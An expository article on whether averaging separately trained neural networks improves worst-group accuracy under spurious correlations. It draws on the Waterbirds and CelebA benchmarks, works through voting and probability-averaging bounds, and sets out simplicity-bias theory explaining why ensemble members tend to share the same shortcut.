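# Whether ensembling independently trained networks improves worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations

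## Spurious features, worst-group accuracy and deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that are trained separately for the same task and whose predictions are averaged. The average is usually more accurate than a single network's prediction, but it takes several times as much computation. A model with high overall accuracy can still fail on a particular kind of input. One frequent cause is a spurious correlation, in which a feature accompanies the correct label in most of the training data. The network comes to depend on that feature and makes errors when it doesn't match the label. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a medical case. Networks for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays depended on the chest drain, a device that doctors insert to treat the condition. They did badly on untreated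 patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Averaging several such networks might correct their individual errors, or the networks might all depend on the drain and fail on the same patients.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

Most research on the problem uses a dataset in which the experimenter controls the correlation. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced one called Waterbirds, in which a network has to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The researchers started from photographs that come with the species and a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95%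 of waterbirds have water behind them and 5% have land, and the proportions are reversed for landbirds.

The bird's appearance is the core feature here, meaning one that predicts the label everywhere. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not in every setting where the model may have to work. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and wrong on the other 240. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over the training data, and this objective does not rule out relying on the background. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that such training will favor the spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

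A group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The table gives each group's size, from *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and one network's accuracy on that group after standard training, from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy |
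|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 72.6% |

The two small groups are the minority groups, and in both the background points to the wrong label. Write $\text{Acc}_g(h)$ for the share of examples in group $g$ that a model $h$ labels correctly, and $w_g$ for the group's share of the training set. The two quantities of interest are then

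$$\text{average accuracy}(h) = \sum_g w_g\,\text{Acc}_g(h), \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}(h) = \min_g \text{Acc}_g(h).$$

For the network in the table the first is 97.3% and the second 72.6%.

Sagawa and colleagues put each type of bird on each background equally often in the test set, because otherwise it would contain too few images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. They then weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions, so that the average describes performance on data like the training data. Counting every test image equally would give the same network an average accuracy of about 86%. Average accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers weight the groups the same way, whereas worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights.

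Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest accuracy the model can have if the proportions of the four groups change, provided the images within each group stay the same. In a forest with many stray ducks, for example, the model's accuracy is still a weighted average of the four group accuracies, with different weights, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them.

### How far the two measures can come apart

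With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds, the same as Liu and colleagues, but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%. Both teams fine-tuned networks on the same data. One known difference is that Liu's team chose its training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, while Sagawa's team used ordinary settings and trained until the network fitted the training data perfectly. The network had in effect memorized the 56 waterbirds on land in the training data, but it still got 40% of new ones wrong. A strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% on average and 21.3% in the worst group, and stopping after a single pass through the data gave 93.8% and 6.7%. Across these four runs, including Liu's, average accuracy varies by less than four points and worst-group accuracy by almost 66.

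The images themselves are not the main cause of the low worst-group accuracy, if they contribute at all. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a method that uses group labels during training reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, so the birds are recognizable on either background.

Some studies use a harsher version of the dataset in which each type of bird always appears on the same type of background, so the training set contains no minority images. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% on the usual version and 46.4% on the harsher one, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

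Waterbirds is old by the field's standards but still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it with worst-group accuracy as the main measure, and Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, observe that researchers judge group-robust training almost entirely by that measure. They also found a gap between the average and the worst group when a model outputs, instead of a single label, a set of labels meant to contain the true one at a stated rate. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of the worst group.

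### CelebA hair color

The other dataset that recurs in this literature is CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces. The task is to classify whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 show women who are not blond, 66,874 show men who are not blond, 22,880 show blond women, and 1,387 (under 1%) show blond men. After standard training, Liu and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 95.6%, but its accuracy on blond men was 47.2%. Its accuracy on the other three groups ranged from 89.1% (blond women) to 99.3% (men who are not blond).

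The shortcut works differently in CelebA than in Waterbirds. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, so a rule that used only gender could do no better than to answer "not blond" every time. Gender still changes the probability that someone is blond, and a network that takes this into account will need more evidence of blond hair to label a man blond than to label a woman blond. CelebA therefore has one group with very low accuracy, blond men, whereas Waterbirds has two, and some of that group's low accuracy comes from the rarity of the blond label itself.

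The group is also small at test time. The test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 47% has a standard error of about 3.7 points. For waterbirds on land, with 642 test images, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Comparing two models on the same images removes some of this noise, but a reported gain of one point on blond men still means only about two more men classified correctly.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) evaluated a range of these benchmarks against three criteria. They argue that on a good benchmark, standard training should fail unevenly across groups, different methods should get different scores, and methods should rank much as they do on other benchmarks that the spurious correlation makes about equally hard. Waterbirds and CelebA did well on these criteria, and several others did not. Still, methods'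 scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with their scores on CelebA, so a result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### How to build a deep ensemble

The usual recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. One fixes an architecture and the training settings and trains $M$ networks, by default five, each on the entire training set. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel. All that differs between them is the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices; hence the name seed ensemble. Given an input $x$, each member $m$ assigns a probability $p_m(y \mid x)$ to every label $y$, and the ensemble takes the mean,

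$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x),$$

and outputs the label with the highest mean probability. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of image, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 20.5% for two, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Most of the gain thus comes early.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a different random sample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this hurt performance, plausibly because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. So in a seed ensemble, where members differ only in their random seed, every member trains on the same data, with the same correlation between background and bird.

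The seed sets the initial weights, the order in which training examples arrive in small batches, and any random changes made to the images, such as cropping or flipping (augmentation). Because the training loss of a neural network has many local optima, different initial weights can lead to different final networks. In the original Waterbirds work, Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained weights and used no augmentation, so two seeds would differ only in the batch order and the initial weights of the new output layer.

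Averaging probabilities can give a different answer from a majority vote because the average takes each network's confidence into account. Suppose three networks look at a waterbird on land and give "waterbird" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40. A majority vote gives "landbird", but the mean probability is 0.58, so the averaged ensemble correctly answers "waterbird". If the probabilities are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.60, the vote is correct, but the mean is 0.42 and the averaged ensemble is wrong. An ensemble can also average the logarithms of the probabilities, but Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that averaging the probabilities themselves is far more common.

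### Why people expected ensembles to help under distribution shift

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles mainly to make predictions less confident on unfamiliar inputs, rather than to improve accuracy. They trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, or trained them on dogs and tested them on other things, and the predictions became less confident as they added members. The intuition is that the training data force the members to agree on familiar inputs but leave them free to differ elsewhere.

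Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several methods under distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data. They corrupted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity each. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on the corrupted images, and under the stronger corruptions their confidence also matched their accuracy best. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters still did worse under medium and strong corruption, which suggested that size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

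Abe and colleagues later disputed that. For single networks, accuracy on ordinary test data predicts accuracy on shifted data quite closely, and they found that ensembles follow the same relationship. An ensemble does better under shift because it does better in general, and a suitably larger single network can match it.

Neither side of this dispute tested minority groups under a spurious correlation. Blur makes every feature harder to read, and a letter shown to a digit classifier has no correct label. A picture of a waterbird in a forest is clear and has a correct label, but the background, which helped the network classify birds in training, strongly suggests a landbird. Separately trained networks may not disagree about such a picture.

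### What a rise in average accuracy leaves open

Increasing a network's size, like ensembling, uses more computation to improve average accuracy, but its effect on worst-group accuracy is mixed. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained increasingly wide networks on CelebA, giving minority groups extra weight in the loss. As width increased, average error fell, but worst-group error rose from about 26% to more than 60%. Pham and colleagues used standard training without extra weights and found that larger pretrained networks improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made little difference on CelebA.

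We cannot tell from average accuracy whether an ensemble helps the worst group. When an ensemble replaces a single network, the change in average accuracy is the sum of the changes in the groups, each multiplied by $w_g$. On Waterbirds the worst group, waterbirds on land, has a weight of only 1.2%. If an ensemble removed every error that the network in the table above makes on landbirds on land and changed nothing else, the average would rise by half a point and worst-group accuracy would stay at 72.6%. If it instead removed every error on waterbirds on land, the average would rise by only a third of a point. The average could also rise while the worst group lost ten points, since a gain of 0.2 points on landbirds on land would more than offset the loss.

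The question is therefore whether $\min_g \text{Acc}_g$ is higher for the ensemble than for its members, and answering it requires separate accuracies for each group. The worst group may also differ between members, because the two minority groups in the table are less than a point apart.

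## What averaging can and cannot correct within a group

An ensemble can be more accurate than its members on waterbirds on land if the members misclassify different images, because the correct votes can then outnumber the wrong ones. Voting cannot correct an image that every member misclassifies. The effect is easiest to calculate for a majority vote between two labels, and much of the calculation also applies to averaged probabilities.

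### The share of seeds that get an image wrong

For a fixed pipeline (the training data, architecture and settings), let $q(x)$ be the share of all possible seeds whose network misclassifies image $x$. A single network's accuracy on a group, averaged over seeds, is then one minus the mean of $q(x)$ over the group's images.

Now let $M$ networks vote on $x$, with $M$ odd so that there are no ties. The seeds have nothing to do with one another, so each network is wrong about this image with probability $q(x)$, independently of the rest. The vote is correct with probability

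$$\sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M}\binom{M}{k}\,(1-q(x))^{k}\,q(x)^{M-k}.$$

As $M$ grows, the probability that the vote classifies $x$ correctly tends to 1 if $q(x)$ is below one half and to 0 if it is above. A vote over very many networks therefore gives each image the label that networks from the pipeline most often assign to it, and its accuracy on a group converges to the share of the group's images with $q(x)<\tfrac12$.

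Condorcet made the same calculation in 1785 to argue for larger juries. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) credits Hansen and Salamon with a version for classifiers. They proved in 1990 that the expected error on an example goes to zero as the ensemble grows, provided the members err independently and less than half the time on that example. The 2011 paper adds that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. In a seed ensemble, independence holds for any one image, but half or more of the networks may get that image wrong.

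Adding members to an ensemble lowers accuracy on examples that averaging gets wrong. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, considers a pool of 101 classifiers, 51 of which misclassify a given example. One classifier picked at random is right 49.5% of the time, but the majority vote of all 101 is always wrong. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, trained a small network to tell melanomas from benign growths and got many different predictions from it by randomly switching off parts of it. As they averaged more predictions, accuracy rose on the images that the average classifies correctly when the number of predictions grows without limit, and fell on the rest. Accuracy on the whole test set showed no steady trend.

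A vote may need many networks to approach its limiting accuracy. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves a bound which implies that, if a single network misclassifies an image $x$ with probability $q(x)<\tfrac12$, a vote of $M$ networks misclassifies it with probability at most $e^{-2M(1/2-q(x))^2}$. This bound shrinks exponentially with $M$, but slowly if $q(x)$ is close to one half. At $q(x)=0.49$, a vote of five networks is right only 51.9% of the time, compared with 51% for a single network.

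### What a vote of five does to a minority group

The table applies the formula to invented minority groups. In the top row, all the networks make the same errors. In the next two rows, each network misclassifies each image independently, with the same probability for every image.

| Images in the group | One network | 5 voters | 25 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% with $q=0$, 40% with $q=1$ | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
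| All with $q=0.4$ | 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 100% |
| All with $q=0.6$ | 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% | 0% |
| One third with $q=0$, two thirds with $q=0.6$ | 60% | 54.5% | 43.6% | 33.3% |
| One third with $q=1$, two thirds with $q=0.4$ | 40% | 45.5% | 56.4% | 66.7% |

If five networks each have 60% accuracy and make identical errors, a majority vote leaves accuracy at 60%. If each network instead misclassifies every image independently with probability $q=0.4$, the vote raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. With $q=0.6$, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 31.7%. The gain and the loss are equal because the vote treats right and wrong answers symmetrically.

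Whether voting helps a group depends on how $q(x)$ varies over its images, not on whether the members' mean accuracy is above 50%. As the last two rows show, voting can lower accuracy on a group where the members average 60% if $q(x)$ is just below one half for many of the images. It can also raise accuracy on a group where they average 40% if $q(x)$ is near zero for the hard images and most members classify the others correctly.

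This also explains how members' errors can be correlated even though their seeds are independent. If $q(x)$ differs between images, an image that one network missed is more likely to be a hard one, so another network is more likely to miss it too. Networks trained on the same data tend to miss the same images.

### The furthest a vote can move a group's accuracy

The members' mean accuracy does limit what a vote can do. Suppose a group has $n$ images and the $M$ members have mean accuracy $a$ on it, so that they give $aMn$ correct answers in all. The vote is right about an image only if at least $(M+1)/2$ of the members are. It can therefore be right about no more than $aMn$ divided by $(M+1)/2$ images. Counting wrong answers in the same way limits the number of images it can get wrong. If $V$ is the vote's accuracy on the group,

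$$1-2(1-a)\frac{M}{M+1}\;\le\; V\;\le\; 2a\,\frac{M}{M+1}.$$

The factor $M/(M+1)$ is less than one, so for any odd number of voters, $V$ lies between $2a-1$ and $2a$, cut off at 0 and 1. A vote can therefore at most double a group's accuracy or its error rate.

Bax proves that the error limit is exact and gives the example of three classifiers that each err 10% of the time. If each pair errs together on a separate 5% of the examples, the majority vote is wrong on 15%. The vote does worst when only a bare majority is wrong on each example it gets wrong, because the members' errors then spoil as many examples as possible. With five members that are each 60% accurate, the vote can be right on every image, if exactly three members are right each time, or on only a third of them.

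These limits are wide for real minority groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues' network correctly classified 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 47.2% of blond men. If five networks had those mean accuracies, the accuracy of their majority vote could be anywhere from 54.3% to 100% on the waterbirds and from 12.0% to 78.7% on the men.

Disagreement, the share of images on which two members predict different labels, often gives a tighter limit. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) prove in *When are ensembles really effective?* that a vote's gain over its members' mean accuracy cannot exceed their average disagreement. With two labels, any loss has the same limit. If a share $q$ of the members is wrong about an image, the vote differs from a randomly chosen member with probability $\min(q,1-q)$. Two randomly chosen members differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is never smaller. So if members disagree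 on 6% of the waterbirds on land, the vote's accuracy there must be within six points of the members' mean.

Disagreement can be measured without labels for the individual images, so it is an easy way to rule out a large effect, but it does not show whether voting helps or harms. Two members disagree on 48% of the images in a group where $q=0.4$ throughout, and also in one where $q=0.6$ throughout, yet voting helps one group and harms the other. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that when the measure is the error rate, any formula for the gain from combining members must depend on the true labels, whatever rule combines them.

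### Averaged probabilities

Voting is limited because it only counts the members' answers, so an ensemble that averages probabilities can go beyond those limits. Mattei and Garreau express the averaged ensemble's accuracy in terms of the margin, which is the probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The ensemble is right when its members' mean margin is positive, even if most of them are wrong.

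The earlier example of three networks showed this for a single image, and the effect can be large across a whole group. Suppose that on every image, four of five networks give the correct label a probability of 0.45 and the other, which varies between images, gives it 0.99. The members' mean accuracy is 20%, but the mean probability is 0.558, so the ensemble's accuracy is 100%, far above the $2a=40\%$ limit for a vote. Conversely, if four networks give the correct label 0.55 and the other gives it 0.01, the mean is 0.442, so members with a mean accuracy of 80% form an ensemble that is always wrong.

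Averaging could thus correctly classify waterbirds on land even if most networks relied on the background, provided that those networks were unsure and the few that relied on the bird were very confident. But if each of five networks assigns at least 84% probability to the label it chooses, the average always agrees with the majority vote and so has the same limits. Two correct networks and three wrong ones can then give the correct label a mean probability of at most 49.6%.

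By analogy with the rule about $q(x)$, the average of a large ensemble classifies an image correctly if the mean probability of the correct label over all seeds is above one half. The pipeline still determines the answer that the average converges to, so adding seeds cannot change that answer.

### Squared error, shared bias and the correlation floor

Another way to see what averaging corrects is to look at the size of the errors instead of counting them. Let $p_m(x)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct label, and $\bar p(x)$ the mean over members. The shortfall $1-p_m$ equals $(1-\bar p)+(\bar p-p_m)$. Squaring this and averaging over the members removes the cross term, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and leaves

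$$(1-\bar p)^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_m)^2-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error is the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this for networks that predict a number and called the variance term the ambiguity. The equation holds for each input, so it also holds on average over any set of inputs, including a minority group. In squared error, an ensemble is therefore never worse than its members' average on any group, and it improves on that average more when the members differ more on the group. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that strongly biased networks compute very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set, so the ensemble's error is essentially the average error of its members.

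To see how the gain depends on the number of members, pick an image from the group at random and train the members with random seeds. Let $b$ be the mean shortfall, $s^2$ its variance, and $r$ the correlation between two members' shortfalls on the same image. The variance of the members' average is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\Big(M s^2+M(M-1)\,r s^2\Big)=s^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\Big).$$

Averaging five members reduces the variance to 20% of $s^2$ if $r=0$, 60% if $r=0.5$, and 92% if $r=0.9$. Adding more members cannot reduce it below 50% at $r=0.5$ or 90% at $r=0.9$, so at $r=0.9$ five members already achieve 8 of the 10 percentage points of reduction that are possible.

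Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, derive the same floor, $rs^2$, for AI agents that estimate a number and share some of their errors. They assume that the estimates are right on average, which leaves the floor as the only error that remains, apart from errors in communication. That assumption cannot hold within a minority group unless the networks are perfect. All the images in a group have the same label, and no probability exceeds one, so the shortfalls are never negative and cannot cancel each other. The squared error of the ensemble on the group is therefore

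$$b^2+s^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\Big).$$

Only the term containing $M$ shrinks as the ensemble grows. The shared bias $b^2$ and the floor $rs^2$ stay the same. For waterbirds on land, $b^2$ would include any general tendency of the networks to favor "landbird" when the background is forest. The floor $rs^2$ reflects that some images in the group are harder than others for all the networks.

The top three rows of the table show that reducing a group's squared error does not always improve its accuracy. Assume that every network is fully confident, so that it gives the correct label a probability of 1 or 0 and the average agrees with the vote. When the members make identical errors, $r=1$ and the squared error stays at 0.40 however many there are. With $q=0.4$ throughout the group, $b^2=0.16$, $s^2=0.24$ and $r=0$, so five members reduce the squared error from 0.40 to 0.208. With $q=0.6$ throughout,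 $b^2=0.36$ and the squared error falls from 0.60 to 0.408. The reduction is 0.192 in both cases, but accuracy rises by 8.3 points when $q=0.4$ and falls by 8.3 points when $q=0.6$, because averaging then concentrates the predictions around a mean on the wrong side of one half.

Mattei and Garreau prove that, for any convex loss, adding members to an ensemble never raises the expected loss. Convex losses include squared error and the log loss that classifiers usually minimize in training. In their skin-cancer experiment, log loss fell even on the images where accuracy was getting worse. A lower loss on a minority group is therefore no evidence that the ensemble classifies more of the group correctly. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) compute a log-likelihood measure of diversity for each group. This measure is the amount by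 which averaging lowers the log loss, so the same caution applies to it.

### When voting helps on the data as a whole

Ensembles usually raise overall accuracy, so real data must be less extreme than the worst cases above. Theisen and colleagues describe a worst case in which slightly more than half of the classifiers misclassify the same small slice of the data and the others make no errors. The majority vote then gets the whole slice wrong, and its error is almost twice the classifiers' average. If the slice were the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and 51% of the networks misclassified all of them, the vote would lower accuracy on that group from the networks' average of 49% to zero and raise overall error from 0.6% to 1.2%.

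To exclude such cases, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition called competence. In the notation used here, an ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$,

$$P\big(t\le q(x)<\tfrac12\big)\;\ge\;P\big(\tfrac12\le q(x)\le 1-t\big).$$

An ensemble is competent if, roughly, images that a large minority of its networks miss are at least as common as images that a small majority miss. The vote of a competent ensemble is provably at least as accurate as its members are on average. In checks on test data for several kinds of model, the condition held almost everywhere. The exceptions were slight violations on two of seven language tasks, both with small test sets.

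The proportion of the error that voting removes depends on the ratio of the members' disagreement to their error rate. For a competent ensemble and two labels, this proportion lies between the ratio minus one and the ratio itself. If $q=0.4$ on every example, the ratio is $0.48/0.40=1.2$, which guarantees that a large vote removes at least a fifth of the error, though in this case it removes all of it. In most of their experiments, the ratio and the proportion of error removed were almost perfectly correlated.

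Both were low for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five image classifiers at many widths and batch sizes, and the ratio fell below one only among ensembles that fit every training example. It was also below one for ensembles of 25 language models on all seven language tasks. Networks trained on Waterbirds often fit the training set perfectly, as Sagawa and colleagues' did, so voting would probably improve their overall accuracy only modestly. This is a guess from other datasets, and it concerns average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy.

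An ensemble can be competent on a whole dataset without being competent on each group. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, though for another purpose. Three quarters of the classifiers always answer with label 1, the rest always answer with label 2, and each label is correct for half of the data. The ensemble is competent overall, and voting leaves overall accuracy at 50%, but it raises accuracy on the examples with label 1 from 75% to 100% and lowers it on those with label 2 from 25% to zero. Overall competence can hide failure even more easily when the group is a small minority. If the networks narrowly misjudge most of that group's images, the ensemble still counts as competent overall when they narrowly get a somewhat larger number of majority images right.

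### How the average misleads

Suppose that 95% of the images belong to the majority group, on which single networks are 96% accurate, and 5% to a minority group, on which they are 60% accurate. Every network misses the same 2% of majority images and misses each image in another 5% with probability $q=0.4$, which together give the 4% error. All the networks make the same errors on the minority group.

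A large ensemble corrects the images with $q=0.4$ and raises majority accuracy from 96% to 98%, but minority accuracy stays at 60%. Total accuracy rises from $0.95\times 96\%+0.05\times 60\%=94.2\%$ to $0.95\times 98\%+0.05\times 60\%=96.1\%$. This removes a third of all errors and would look like a clear success in a paper that reported only the average, even though the minority's share of the remaining errors rises from 34% to 51%.

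## Why separately trained networks often learn the same shortcut

Most networks from a pipeline might misclassify the same waterbird on land partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore harder ones. Researchers had mostly seen this bias as a benefit because it could explain why large networks generalize well instead of memorizing. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* and tested whether ensembles remove them.

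### Linear and slab features

Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which each example is a list of numbers and each position in the list is one feature. A linear feature has values between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold at zero separates them. In a $k$-slab feature, the labels alternate across $k$ separate intervals of values. A 3-slab feature, for example, can have positive examples at both ends and negative ones in the middle.

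A feature's simplicity is the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy using only that feature. A linear feature needs one piece and a $k$-slab needs $k-1$, so a 5-slab needs four.

The linear feature also has a noisy version, in which a share $p$ of the examples get a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of their label. A classifier that uses only this feature has to guess on these examples and will be right about half the time, so its best possible accuracy is $1-p/2$.

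In an image test, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit (from the MNIST dataset) on top of a photograph (from CIFAR-10). One class pairs the digit zero with cars, and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. The digit is the simple feature and the vehicle is the complex one.

### Randomizing a feature to see whether a network uses it

One can test whether a trained network uses a feature by replacing that feature's value in every test example with the value from another random example, leaving everything else unchanged. The network depends on the feature if accuracy drops to 50%, and doesn't use it if the outputs stay the same.

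When Shah and colleagues randomized the simplest feature, their networks did no better than chance. When they randomized all the complex features at once, the networks' accuracy and confidence barely changed. This was true even with one linear feature and 249 complex ones. Without the linear feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so the complex features were not too hard to learn. On the stacked images, four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

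The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. When a noisy linear feature allowed 95% accuracy and 7-slab features allowed 100%, the networks reached only about 94% to 95%, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. Changing the optimizer, activation function or initial weight scale made no difference in similar experiments. Ensemble members could therefore differ in much more than their random seeds and still rely on the same feature.

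Transformers have this simplicity bias too. *Sometimes less is more*, an October 2026 paper on features defined by whether a set of bits has an even or odd sum, cites a finding from earlier that year that the bias is so strong that researchers can construct noisy datasets transformers fail to learn.

### Why the linear weight grows and the slab weight does not

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for networks with one hidden layer. In their data, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first coordinate is linear, with $x_1=y$. The second is a 3-slab, where $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random when $y=+1$, and 0 when $y=-1$. The other $d-2$ coordinates are noise. Either of the first two coordinates is enough to classify every example correctly.

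The network has $k$ hidden units. A unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$ contributes $v\max(0,w\cdot x)$ to the output $f(x)$, so it is active only on examples with $w\cdot x>0$. The outgoing weights are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt k$, and the incoming weights start near zero. Training minimizes the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, which keeps pushing on an example until $yf(x)$ reaches 1. Until then, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the unit's weight on coordinate $i$ by

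$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,v\times\text{the average of } y\,x_i \text{ over all examples, counting inactive ones as }0.$$

For the linear coordinate, $y\,x_1=1$ on every example, so the average is the share of examples on which the unit is active. This share starts at about half, because the many noise coordinates determine whether the unit is active. The linear weight therefore changes by about $\eta v/2$, in the same direction at every step.

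For the slab coordinate, $y\,x_2$ is 0 on negative examples and is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often on positive ones. The $+1$ and $-1$ contributions cancel unless the unit is active more often on one kind of positive example. Only the slab weight can cause such a difference, and because that weight starts near zero, its growth also starts near zero.

The growing linear weight then makes the cancellation more complete. A unit with positive $v$ becomes active on nearly all positive examples, whatever the sign of $x_2$, while a unit with negative $v$ becomes active only on negative examples, where $x_2=0$. Since $yf(x)$ rises by about $\eta/4$ per step, it approaches 1 after about $4/\eta$ steps, and little error remains. By then the linear weight has size about $2/\sqrt k$, and the slab weight is smaller by a factor of at least roughly $\sqrt d$.

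The theorem holds with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows, so almost any random initialization leads to this result. Half of the units have positive $v$ and together contribute about $x_1$ when $x_1$ is positive, and the other half do the same when it is negative. Every seed thus produces approximately the function $f(x)=x_1$, and so does an ensemble that averages any number of seeds. If $x_1$ pointed to the wrong label in some group at test time, all the members would be wrong there.

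The proof depends on the symmetry of the slab, whose values have no linear correlation with the label. A real core feature, such as the shape of a bird's bill, may have such a correlation, and its weight could then also grow from the start.

### Two ensembles, one of which improves

Shah and colleagues trained ensembles on two artificial datasets. They kept the training sets small enough for single networks to overfit, so that averaging had errors to correct.

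In the first dataset every coordinate is a noise-free 5-slab, so all the features are equally simple and predictive. A single network reached about 75% test accuracy. Networks with different initial weights relied on different slabs and made different mistakes. Ensembles of five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and ensembles of ten improved it by about 20%.

The second dataset has one linear feature with $p=0.5$ and several noise-free 7-slabs. A single network was again about 75% accurate, but this time ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. Every network had learned the noisy linear feature, and they misclassified the same examples.

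This linear shortcut allows an accuracy of at most $1-0.5/2=75\%$, which the networks had already reached. The ensemble could have done better only if some of its members had used the slabs, and none did. A single network's accuracy was about the same in both experiments, so it didn't indicate whether an ensemble would help.

These are overall accuracies, but the second experiment also contains something like a minority group: the quarter of the data in which the linear feature has the wrong sign for the label. A network with its threshold at zero gets all of these examples wrong and the rest right. If every member does this, the ensemble's accuracy on that quarter is also zero.

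The first experiment shows that simplicity bias does not always make networks agree, because several features can be tied for simplest. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles improve accuracy in practice by combining several simple, noisy features such as color and texture.

### Whether the seed affects which features a network learns

Later theory covers a wider range of data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) assume that the features are independent within each class and that exactly one of them is linearly separable. They prove that if training of an infinitely wide network converges, and some technical conditions hold, the final classifier uses only the linearly separable feature, no matter how many others would also suffice.

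The seed does not affect this result, partly because the network is infinitely wide. Its units initially point in every direction, so every seed gives the same starting point. A network of ordinary size has a limited number of units, and a seed could leave it without one near some useful direction.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, deal with networks of finite width. They start training from very small weights, so the network's output is close to zero for every example and the hidden units barely affect one another. Each unit's early growth then depends on the direction $v$ of its incoming weights through

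$$G(v)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\max(0,v\cdot x_i),$$

which measures how well the unit's output matches the labels of the $n$ training examples. (The proof uses a slightly smoothed version.) Each unit turns toward a direction where $G$ is more strongly positive or negative, and it grows faster the larger $|G|$ is. The units that reach the highest peaks of $|G|$ soon outgrow all the others. The seed determines where each unit starts, but the peaks depend only on the data.

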